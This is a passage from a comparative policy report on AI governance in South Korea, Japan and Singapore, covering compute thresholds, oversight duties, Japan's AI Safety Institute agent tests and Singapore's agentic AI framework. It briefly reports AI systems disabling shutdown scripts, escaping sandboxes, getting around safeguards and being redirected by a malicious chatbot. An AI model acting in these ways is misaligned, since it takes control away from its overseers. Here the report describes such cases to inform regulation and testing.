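Finally, operators must document all of this, keep the records for five years, and publish the main points, except trade secrets, at their premises or on their website. They must also publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. This makes accountability unusually personal and gives someone inside the company a good reason to check that the system can be stopped.

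The decree spares companies some duplicate work. A company that builds on a developer's system without substantially changing it counts as having dealt with risk management, explanation and user protection if the developer has already done so. This does not cover human oversight. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool, for example, has changed the model's purpose and takes on the developer's duties. Operators can also rely on equivalent measures they have taken under certain other laws.

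Impact assessment, under Article 35, is softer. The ministry's impact assessment guideline quotes the Act as requiring operators only to "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they offer a high-impact product. The draft version asked them to:

- identify the people affected and the rights at stake
- examine the social and economic effects and how people use the system
- choose measures for the evaluation
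- plan for prevention, compensation and improvement

Public bodies must give priority to products that have gone through an assessment. Companies that sell to hospitals or city governments therefore have a stronger commercial reason to do one than companies that sell only to private firms.

### The compute threshold

The first criterion for the high-performance track is the total computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic operations).

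A common rule of thumb estimates the total number of operations used in training as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only part of its network at a time, only the active parameters count.

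Take a model with 5 × 10¹¹ (500 billion) active parameters, trained on 3.4 × 10¹³ (34 trillion) tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOPs

This model just reaches the threshold. A smaller one with 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens does not:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

That is about an eleventh of the Korean threshold, and it also falls just short of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

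The decree's threshold of 10²⁶ is the total number of operations used in training, however long training takes. People often misread it as a speed. The Asia Business Daily, for example, wrote it as "10^26 FLOPS", which normally means operations per second. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ per second and reach 10²⁶ in about 145 days. If the threshold were a speed, a company would need more than ten million times as many chips to come under the rule.

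The ministry's draft guidelines allowed operators to measure compute by theoretical estimate, by statistical methods or from hardware logs. The total is cumulative, so further training presumably adds to it. A model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would then exceed the threshold after another 10²⁵.

### Which models the safety duties cover

Under the final decree, Article 32 applies to a system only if it meets the compute threshold, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have a broad and serious effect on people's fundamental rights. The ministry confirmed in January 2026 that a system has to meet all three conditions. The draft decree had combined the threshold with criteria that the minister would announce later, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*.

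Neither of the added conditions has a numerical threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs can still fall outside the track if its technology has become ordinary, which happens quickly in AI. A model trained efficiently with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs also falls outside, however dangerous its abilities are.

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, met the compute standard, although it expected some to meet it soon. The large models of 2026 came later, and at least one of them probably meets it. But developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular model does. Even when they can, they have to guess how the ministry would judge the other two conditions.

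### The duties for high-performance AI

The ministry intends these duties to prevent major damage if a highly advanced AI system becomes uncontrollable, Digital Today reports. Of all the Korean rules, they come closest to addressing loss of control. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the science minister.

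The ministry issued the final guidelines on the day the Act took effect. They cover continuous monitoring, escalation of incidents within the company and reports to outside authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* (2026). The drafts of September 2025 went into more detail on incidents. An operator should monitor the system in real time and grade incidents by severity. If a release causes trouble, the operator should stop it or return to an earlier version, tell users where appropriate, and afterwards study what went wrong. The draft notice also set deadlines for reports to the ministry:

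| Event | Deadline in the draft notice |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that the duties apply | Three months |
| A material change or a new risk | One month |
| A serious incident | Seven days |
| Afterwards | Every year |

The draft limited "risk" to what is technically foreseeable. A model disabling its own shutdown script probably counts as foreseeable now, since TC260 and others have described such cases. A new kind of failure might not, although it could be the most dangerous.

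### Fines, orders and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$21,000. An operator can be fined directly for failing to notify users in advance or, if it is a large foreign company, for failing to appoint a representative in South Korea. The duty to appoint a representative applies to companies without a Korean office that have at least a trillion won in total annual revenue, ten billion won in AI revenue or a million daily Korean users. For a company with a trillion won in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue.

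If an operator breaches the labelling rules or the high-impact duties, the ministry first issues a corrective order, and fines the operator only if it disobeys. Cooley notes that the ministry can order the suspension of a service that threatens safety, and a week offline would cost most companies far more than the 30 million won fine.

The Act's duties already apply, but the ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year, so fines will not begin before late January 2027. The ministry can still open an investigation during this period, though it says it will do so only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage on a national scale. A company that forgets a label will get advice instead.

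*AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that the Act's first year has focused on guidance rather than punishment, and that Amazon's cloud business considers this a useful example for other countries. A large provider can be expected to favor a regulator that gives advice, but a slow start is sensible while operators and officials are still learning what the terms mean.

### Too broad, or too weak?

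Critics attack the Act from opposite sides. ITIF is an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology. Its report *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects to the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers", and recommends that lawmakers narrow the definition of "AI system" to systems that create new governance problems. The Korean edition adds that compute thresholds, labels and reporting duties create paperwork without making companies truly accountable.

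The Act defines AI broadly, as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities" in CSET's translation, which could include a chess program. But the definition alone places almost no burden on companies, because the duties apply only to systems in one of the three tracks. A stronger criticism is that the boundary of high-impact AI is unclear. Industry was still asking for clearer criteria six months after the Act took effect, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

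ITIF is also partly right about procedure, since a company could keep five years of records about an emergency stop without ever testing it. But after an accident, the records help investigators find out who was in charge and which risks the company had identified.

Min argues the opposite in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, and plenty of evidence supports this view. The fines are tiny for a large company, the grace period postpones them, and a system can be exempt from the strictest rules on use if a person takes part in the final decision. The main counter-argument is that the ministry can issue suspension orders, but this power will not deter companies for long if the ministry never uses it.

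Both objections can be true. A small firm may spend months working out whether its hiring software is high-impact, while a large firm can treat the maximum fine as a minor expense.

The ministry replies that it deliberately kept regulation to a minimum. Kim Kyung-man, its director general for AI policy, described the Act as "setting a benchmark to move forward globally" rather than as regulation. To reduce uncertainty, the ministry has promised to add to its guidelines during the grace period, and it runs a help desk where companies can ask questions anonymously. This is a fair answer to the firms that worry about scope, but it more or less concedes Min's point about force.

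### Amendments in the first year

Parliament amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it had taken effect. Some of the changes applied from 22 January 2026. The rest followed on 21 July, together with a revised decree that the government had approved a week earlier, as MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports. The changes promote the use of AI. Public bodies now give priority to certain AI products when they buy, start-ups get more support, and the state helps people who have difficulty using AI. The draft of the revised decree included job seekers and farmers in that group, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The amendment left the disputed regulatory duties and penalties unchanged, MLex notes.

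On 21 August 2026 the government also published national AI Ethics Principles, which set out shared values for developing and using AI. The introduction lists excessive reliance on AI and weakened human autonomy among the concerns.

Members of parliament have since proposed changes to the duties themselves, introducing nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would reduce the burden on businesses. One would remove the labelling requirement when AI has only helped with simple edits such as colour correction. Another would have developers add machine-readable marks and leave visible labels to the companies that offer the service.

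Other bills would tighten control. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which could include models below the compute threshold. Another would count AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. A third would require operators to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably fall outside the current rules for both high-impact and high-performance AI, because routine payments are not among the listed fields and few agents run on models above the compute threshold. In early August, all nine bills were still at the committee or public notice stage.

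## Japan: a promotion law and detailed guidelines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. That made Japan the second major Asia-Pacific economy with a comprehensive AI law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. South Korea's law, passed five months earlier, includes fines and specific duties for companies, while the Japanese Act has no fines and hardly any duties. Most of what Japan expects on safety and human control appears in voluntary guidelines.

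The government had signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Japan's partners then moved in opposite directions, with the EU adopting its AI Act and the United States revoking its executive order on AI in January 2025. In February 2025 a government study group recommended a law that would give official guidelines and fact-finding a legal basis, according to *日本のAI法制* (2026), an overview by the law firm One Asia Lawyers. An official outline on the government website Japanese Law Translation gives two reasons for the Act: Japan lags behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens are worried about AI.

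### A law addressed mostly to the government

The Act's purpose is to promote AI research, development and use in order to improve people's lives and develop the economy. Most of its 28 articles give tasks to the state, such as sharing computing facilities and training specialists. Article 3 states that wrongful or inappropriate uses of AI could facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency and "other necessary measures". No article mentions human oversight or a way to stop a system.

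Article 7, the most important article for companies, covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or uses AI in a business. In the English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), these companies are "to endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with the measures of national and local governments. The duty to cooperate is firmer than the call to use AI, but the Act sets no penalty for breaking it.

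Under Article 16, the government gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. This power to investigate is weak. Officials can ask a company what happened, and Article 7 obliges it to cooperate, but the Act does not let them search its offices or order it to suspend a service. Diet committees asked the government to protect trade secrets and avoid burdening companies heavily when it investigates.

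One Asia Lawyers point out that Article 16 requires the government to act on its findings, rather than just allowing it to. They also cite press reports that officials are considering naming the company in some cases. Being named could hurt a consumer brand more than one of South Korea's small fines, though it would matter less to a little-known company.

The Act does not say whether it covers foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that discussions in the Diet indicated that it should. The responsible minister gave the example of a foreign company that offers AI in Japanese to people in Japan. Unlike South Korea's law, the Act does not require such companies to appoint a local representative, so officials may have nobody in the country to advise.

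### The basic plan and the guideline under the Act

The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and all other cabinet ministers are members. The headquarters drafts a national basic plan, which the cabinet adopts. The first plan, dated 23 December 2025, aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It has four policies: using AI, building it, making it more trustworthy, and adapting society to work with it.

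The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026 and intends to revise it every year for now. Because AI agents have advanced quickly, the new plan calls for a fundamental rethink of how organisations make decisions and do their work. It also promises that the government will carry out its role under Article 16 more quickly. If organisations hand more decisions to agents, officials will probably have more cases to look into.

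Article 13 tells the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. The Headquarters adopted the main one on 19 December 2025. It sets no absolute standard of appropriate AI and leaves each organisation to decide what to do in light of the system's purpose and its own role. One Asia Lawyers list the five things it asks of companies and research bodies:

- govern AI over its whole life cycle, with senior managers involved
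- be open about training data, limits and prohibited uses
- reduce the risk of criminal misuse, and develop ways to mark AI output
- plan for failures, so that damage stays small and recovery is quick
- consider the interests of those who hold the data

The third item, on safety, covers misuse and labelling. The fourth is more about controllability and is close to the Chinese framework's advice on returning to manual methods.

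### The AI Guidelines for Business

The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) give companies much more detail. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry merged three older documents into the first version in April 2024 and published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The guidelines are not binding. The main part explains what companies should aim for and why, and an appendix covers how to do it.

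The guidelines set out ten common principles. Seven concern a company's own conduct: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three, which companies pursue with the rest of society, are education, fair competition and innovation.

The ministries then give separate lists to developers, providers and business users. A provider here is a company that builds AI into a product or service and supplies it to others. A business user is what this reference calls a deployer. The guidelines do not cover people who use AI privately.

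| Principle | Developer | Provider | Business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Suitable training data, safe design, guidance on safe use | Measures against risks; service within the developer's intended scope | Use as the provider intended |
| Fairness | Bias in data and algorithms | Bias in settings and data | Bias in inputs and prompts |
| Privacy | Proper handling of personal data in training | Privacy safeguards and responses to violations | Care with the personal data that staff enter |
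| Security | Security by design; attention to new attacks | Safeguards and repair of vulnerabilities | Security measures in use |
| Transparency | Records for later checks; information for others | System documents; information for others | Information for those concerned |
| Accountability | Explanations to providers; development records | Explanations to users; service terms | Explanations to those concerned; compliance with agreements |

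A provider can keep a product within its safe scope only if the developer has said what that scope is, and a business user depends on its provider in the same way. The ministries therefore advise companies to specify in their contracts who is responsible for what. A voluntary recommendation can become binding when it is written into a contract, because a customer can enforce the contract's terms.

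Controllability comes under the safety principle. Companies should make sure that people can control an AI system "as necessary", including by monitoring it regularly and objectively. How much control is necessary depends on the system's purpose and on the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies should also decide in advance what to do if a system becomes unsafe. Developers should set requirements for limiting risks, which the ministries say include losing control of a robot connected to the AI system.

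The guidelines cover human intervention in decisions under fairness. To prevent unfair results, companies should "consider implementing timely human interventions" instead of leaving the decision to AI alone. A company that considers intervention and decides against it has still followed this wording. The ministries also want companies to guard against automation bias. They suggest training staff in the system's limits and having reviewers think through the reasons for a decision themselves before approving it. This goes further than South Korea's exception for systems with a person in the final decision, because it concerns what the reviewer does.

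Version 1.2 adds definitions of AI agents and physical AI. The ministries define an agent as AI that perceives its environment and acts autonomously towards a specific goal, even if its autonomy is limited. Physical AI senses its surroundings and acts on them without human intervention. According to the ministries' March 2026 summary of the changes, the update also sets out the risks of both technologies because advisers had asked for concrete risks and countermeasures. The advisers had also worried that the guidelines were getting too long for small businesses and local governments. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that the ministries are considering a user's handbook and a chatbot to help readers.

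### What the AI Safety Institute tests

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024 inside a government technology agency. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2026), now in version 1.20, helps developers and providers test systems built on large language models. Version 1.20 lists the properties to evaluate in this order:

1. control of harmful output
2. prevention of false information and manipulation
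3. fairness and inclusion
4. handling of high-risk and unintended uses
5. privacy
6. security
7. explainability
8. robustness, or stable behaviour with unexpected inputs
9. data quality
10. verifiability, or whether records allow later checks
11. observation and control, for agents only

Testing follows the stages of the system's development. Developers check the training data first and then the model. Providers test the complete system before release, and testing continues while people use it. The people responsible for building or supplying the system do most of this testing, although AISI also recommends involving independent experts from inside or outside the company.

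To check for harmful output, a tester might ask the system about terrorism or chemical weapons and see whether it refuses, or measure how offensive its answers are. AISI sets no pass mark for these tests, so a Japanese provider decides for itself whether a score is good enough. A Chinese provider preparing its filing must meet set percentages.

AISI added the eleventh item in July 2026, along with questions about agents under several older headings. It had concluded from its research and interviews that preventive measures, such as restricting an agent's permissions, would not prevent every problem, so a company also needs to observe what the agent does and be able to stop or correct it. AISI Japan's summary of the revision (2026) counts this item as two new perspectives because it has separate parts on the agent's autonomous behaviour and on its dealings with the outside world.

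The first part covers agents that drift from their original goal, have their memory tampered with, or win a user's trust to get around safeguards. Testers check whether the company can detect these problems and whether a person can step in when a high-risk task, such as deleting files or gaining extra permissions, goes wrong. The second part covers outside tools, other agents and physical machines. An agent that operates a machine must not be able to bypass the machine's safety devices.

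AISI distinguishes between reviewing a system's design on paper and testing the system in realistic conditions. A reviewer might confirm from the specifications that an agent has a stop function, but someone still has to trigger a fault to see whether the function works. This makes Japan's account of controllability one of the more practical in the region.

The institute also describes three degrees of autonomy. An assistive agent follows a person's instructions. A semi-autonomous agent handles ordinary tasks itself but needs a person's approval for high-risk decisions. A fully autonomous agent works without continuous supervision, but within limits and monitoring that people have set beforehand. For guidance on managing agents, AISI refers readers to the business guidelines and to Singapore's framework for agentic AI.

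AISI Japan has a separate guide for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find out whether a system's safeguards hold. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into three stages: planning and preparation, planning and conducting the attacks, and reporting the results with a plan for improvements. The March 2025 version added a worked example in which testers attack a system that looks up documents before it answers (AISI's page on the guide describes the change). Such a system needs its own tests because an attacker can attack the documents as well as the model.

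### Human intervention, from the law to a lawsuit

Suppose a recruitment company uses an AI system that rejects job applicants without anyone reading their applications. The AI Promotion Act doesn't forbid this, and the plan and guidelines discussed here offer increasingly specific advice, none of it compulsory. The basic plan calls for trustworthy AI but gives the company no instructions. The guideline under Article 13 puts human-centricity first among its ten elements and calls for senior managers to monitor AI. Only the business guidelines raise the idea of a person intervening in the decision itself. If the system is an agent, AISI's guide adds a way to test whether that person can stop it.

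If the company ignores all of this, it faces no fine under the Act. The government could study the case, advise the company and perhaps name it publicly. The company faces a greater risk from laws that predate the Act. For example, it must still comply with the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, and an applicant who suffers harm may be able to claim damages.

The company can't shift the blame to the software, because an AI agent has no legal personality in Japan. JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese body that works on digital policy, explains that responsibility falls on the agent's developer, provider or user. In April 2026 the economy ministry published guidance on how existing civil liability law applies to AI, which distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that a person relies on or that replaces human judgement. The recruitment system clearly replaces human judgement. A court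 would not have to treat a breach of the business guidelines as negligence, but an applicant's lawyer could well cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does.

Public contracts are another source of pressure. In May 2025 the government adopted a guideline for ministries that buy and use generative AI, which takes the business guidelines into account. A supplier that cannot explain how people supervise its system may therefore lose a contract to one that can. That would be a purchasing decision, not a penalty, and it would matter little to a company that sells only to private customers.

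### Speed, and the lack of evidence on compliance

The two ministries defend voluntary guidance by arguing that legislation lags behind technology and that detailed obligations might hold back innovation. They also see AI as a way to partly offset Japan's shrinking workforce, which makes delays in adopting it more harmful.

Japan's voluntary guidance has so far moved faster than binding rules elsewhere. AISI published tests for agents in July 2026, while a South Korean bill to limit agents' permissions was still in its early stages that August. The EU has had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. Voluntary guidance is also easier to correct, since a ministry can revise a poor recommendation without going back to parliament.

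Supporters also expect Japanese companies to follow official guidance without the threat of a fine. This is plausible for large firms that deal with ministries regularly and care about their reputation, but there is little evidence on how companies behave. Before the latest update, the ministries surveyed businesses about their use of the guidelines. Such a survey can show that a company has consulted the guidelines, but not whether its reviewers ever overrule the AI.

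Under the G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan launched, developers of advanced AI can publish reports on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese companies, had done so by April 2025, and 25, including nine Japanese companies, had done so by March 2026. These reports give only a partial picture because they come from the organisations most willing to be examined. The absence of sanctions matters most for less willing companies. For example, a recruitment firm that saves money by dismissing its human reviewers has no strong reason to rehire them because of a guideline.

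### Moves towards binding rules

The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary measures. When the Diet committees approved the bill, they asked the government to consider regulation, with stricter rules for greater risks, if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The second basic plan goes further and promises an active and continuous review of AI rules, including the Act. One Asia Lawyers regard the Act as a first step toward stricter regulation. Their account of developments up to August 2026 includes no bill that would place new safety duties on companies.

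The government is also working on a code for generative AI that covers intellectual property and transparency. Under its "comply or explain" approach, a company either follows each principle or says publicly why it does not. The consultation closed in January 2026, and the final text was still pending in August. If officials applied the same method to human oversight, the recruitment company could keep rejecting applicants automatically, but it would have to explain its reasons publicly.

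## Singapore: voluntary frameworks, from automated decisions to AI agents

Japan's AI Safety Institute refers companies that want advice on managing AI agents to guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency for media and digital technology. IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 22 January and a longer version, 1.5, on 20 May. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents themselves or buy them. Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026) points out that the framework has no regulatory requirements, unlike the EU's approach.

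Singapore had already published guidance for two earlier kinds of AI. The first Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2019 with a second edition in 2020, dealt mainly with systems that make or support decisions, such as credit scoring. Companies were to choose between a human in, over or out of the loop based on how likely and severe the harm could be, an approach ASEAN later borrowed. A framework for generative AI followed in May 2024, including advice on incident reporting, independent testing and marking the origin of content. Agents add a further problem because they can act on their mistakes. An agent that invents a refund policy may pay out money as well as mislead the customer.

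### Setting limits before launch

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. For example, an agent that can only read files has a small action-space even if it has a lot of autonomy.

An organisation should first decide whether a task suits an agent. The possible damage depends on how much error the field tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but nobody can recall an email it sent to a customer. Mistakes become more likely with greater autonomy, harder tasks and more exposure to untrusted material such as web pages. Version 1.5 adds to these factors the complexity of the whole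 system and reliance on an outside supplier, since the deployer may see little of how a bought agent works.

The organisation then sets limits:

- Give the agent only the tools and data it needs for the task.
- Make it follow a set procedure where one exists.
- Run risky work, such as executing code, in an isolated environment, and have a way to take the agent offline.
- Give each agent its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent, and keep a central register.
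- Never let a user grant an agent more access than the user has.

IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt. An agent may ignore or misread an instruction not to open a database, but it can't open one that the system blocks. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, applies this approach extensively in its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

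IMDA lists five harmful outcomes: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It does not list resistance to shutdown separately, although China's TC260 describes several such cases. Enforced limits also help against resistance, because a missing permission stops an agent whether it has misunderstood its task or is deliberately evading control, unless it finds a way around the block.

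### Dayos: sorting requests by risk

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT help desk software with an agent. The agent reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

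| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked confirms it; no engineer takes part |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | The agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it first |
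| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work without the agent |

For Tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer checks a sample in biweekly audits. The switch took 45 days and saves US$121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos concluded that agents are not yet mature enough for Tier 3. It will reconsider particular actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been shown to work in practice.

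The tiers focus engineers' attention where mistakes would do the most harm, but Tier 1 depends heavily on the assumption that its actions are fully reversible. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset a colleague's password, Dayos can change the password back, but the impostor still knows whatever he has read. The employee's confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the impostor who made the request also confirms it. Dayos reports the savings but no error rate, so it is hard to tell how often the agent gets a request wrong.

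### Why a person's approval can fail

The second part of the framework is about keeping people accountable. Organisations should divide responsibilities between managers, product teams, security staff and users, and settle in contracts what their suppliers must do. They should also define checkpoints where the agent has to wait for a person:

- high-stakes decisions, such as a final decision in health care or law
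- irreversible actions, such as deleting data for good, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain sum

How well a checkpoint works depends on the person reviewing the agent's actions. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system too much because it is usually right, so a more reliable agent gives its reviewer more reason to stop checking. IMDA also warns of alert fatigue, which sets in when people receive too many requests, and of agents whose human-like manner influences their reviewers.

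Suppose an agent sends an employee 200 payments a day to approve, one of which is wrong. Checking them at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, and her care makes no difference to the result for the 199 correct payments. After a month, she would probably no longer be reading each one closely.

Some reviewers lack the knowledge to judge what they approve. For example, a non-programmer who uses an agent to write software can approve the code but can't tell whether it is robust. Reading the agent's explanation may not help much. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect why it acted.

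In January, IMDA recommended regular audits of human oversight but said little about how to do them. Version 1.5 suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long each review takes. A low override rate may mean reviewers are approving actions without checking them, and very short response times may mean bias or fatigue. Organisations can also look for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Requests for approval should be short and state the risk clearly, and a reviewer may have to write down a reason before deciding on a high-risk action. If no supervisor can be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

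Over a short period, the override rate may not distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. In the payments example, a perfect reviewer rejects 0.5% of requests and a careless one rejects none, a difference small enough for chance to hide. Response times are more informative, since someone who clears 200 payments in twenty minutes has spent an average of six seconds on each. A company that wants firmer evidence could include a few payments that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches.

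South Korea's science ministry could use measures like these to check that a person really makes the final decision in systems exempt from its high-impact category.

### Testing, staged rollout and monitoring

The third part consists of technical controls. Testers should examine everything the agent does as well as its final answer, checking whether it uses the right tools with the right inputs, follows company policy and asks for approval when it should. Because an agent may behave differently each time, they should repeat the tests and vary the conditions. They should also test agents as a group if the agents will work together.

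Google and three Singapore agencies tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. One agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it knew. In another trial, testers had a malicious chatbot give instructions to an agent, and in some instances the agent then went to arbitrary web addresses. Testers could have missed both problems if they had checked only whether the agent completed its task.

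GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, rolled out AI coding agents in stages. These agents plan and carry out programming tasks over several steps. GovTech first tested for common failures, such as invented facts and manipulation by attackers. It then gave its developers Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026.

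In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a way to reach approved MCP servers from an isolated environment, and had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase, which was starting when IMDA published the case, would extend access to developers in other agencies and later to contractors. Connections to outside tools would begin with Figma, a design program.

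The agents kept asking developers for permission to run commands. To reduce the mental load, GovTech gave developers the option of a sandbox built into the operating system, where an agent can run some commands without asking each time. GovTech also simplified its MCP arrangements, because complicated local set-ups discouraged people from using them.

The sandbox is a sensible answer to alert fatigue because developers can focus on commands that affect something outside it. But this relies on the sandbox instead of the reviewer to prevent harm, and TC260 has described models breaking out of isolated test environments. GovTech's decision to keep critical systems out of the first phase was therefore as important as the sandbox.

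After launch, organisations should log each step an agent takes in records that nobody can delete, and set thresholds for alerts about problems such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should halt the agent until a person has looked at it. A catastrophic failure may call for shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. Larger changes, such as a new underlying model, should trigger a fresh review.

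The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), covers a popular open-source agent. It advises rebuilding the agent's environment from a known good version after an attack, and including the agent's memory in the recovery. Merely stopping and restarting the agent may bring back instructions the attacker planted.

### What users should know

The last part of the framework covers the people who use agents. When customers interact with an agent, they should be told that it is an agent, what it is allowed to do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Workday, a business software company, gives users of its human resources agents factsheets that also list what the agents cannot do, such as make hiring decisions.

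Employees who work with agents need training as well. They should know the common failures, such as an agent that gets stuck in a loop after an error, and have a way to report them. IMDA is also concerned about the loss of basic skills. If agents take over the entry-level work that new staff learn from, an organisation may have nobody who can do a critical job by hand when the agent is unavailable.

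Large companies can hire specialists to work this out. The government aims partly to spread that expertise to small and medium-sized firms, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). Version 1.5 is more than fifty pages long, though, and may be hard to read for a small business that uses one agent to answer messages.

### What AI Verify tests

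AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that IMDA introduced in 2022, originally for conventional models such as one that scores loan applicants. A company uses it to test its own model and produce a report. The software tests fairness by comparing the model's results for different groups, robustness by checking whether altered inputs disrupt its predictions, and explainability by identifying which factors influence those predictions most.

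The rest of the framework's eleven principles depend on process checks. For human agency and oversight, a company answers questions about its procedures and cites documents as evidence. A bank could therefore show through AI Verify that it has a policy for overriding its model without showing that an override works. Japan's AI Safety Institute makes the same distinction between reviewing a design on paper and testing it in realistic conditions.

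IMDA has since added a starter kit for testing applications based on large language models. In January 2026 it was also developing guidelines for testing agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI). Singapore's work to match AI Verify to foreign frameworks and its joint tests with other countries build on the same tools.

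### Where binding law comes in

Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the framework, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that they remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. If an agent leaks customer records, for example, its owner may have broken the Personal Data Protection Act. The maximum fine is S$1 million or, for larger companies, 10% of annual turnover in Singapore if that is higher. This is a far stronger deterrent than South Korea's maximum of 30 million won.

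Contract law also applies to automated transactions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The exchange had reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The court held the exchange to the contracts and looked at what the programmer had known or believed, since the programs only did what he had written. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent based on a language model, because its developer can't foresee each decision. A company that lets such an agent buy and sell on its behalf would be unwise to count on a court undoing a bad deal.

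Some sectors face closer supervision. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. Banks therefore have a reason to keep people in charge that businesses MAS does not supervise, such as furniture shops, do not have. Bank of Singapore, a private bank, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, for example. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them, and designated employees check and approve the result. In health care, AI software that diagnoses patients generally must be registered as a medical device.

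Singapore has chosen voluntary frameworks for general AI governance, but it also legislates against particular uses of AI. A 2024 law prohibits deepfakes of candidates during elections.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

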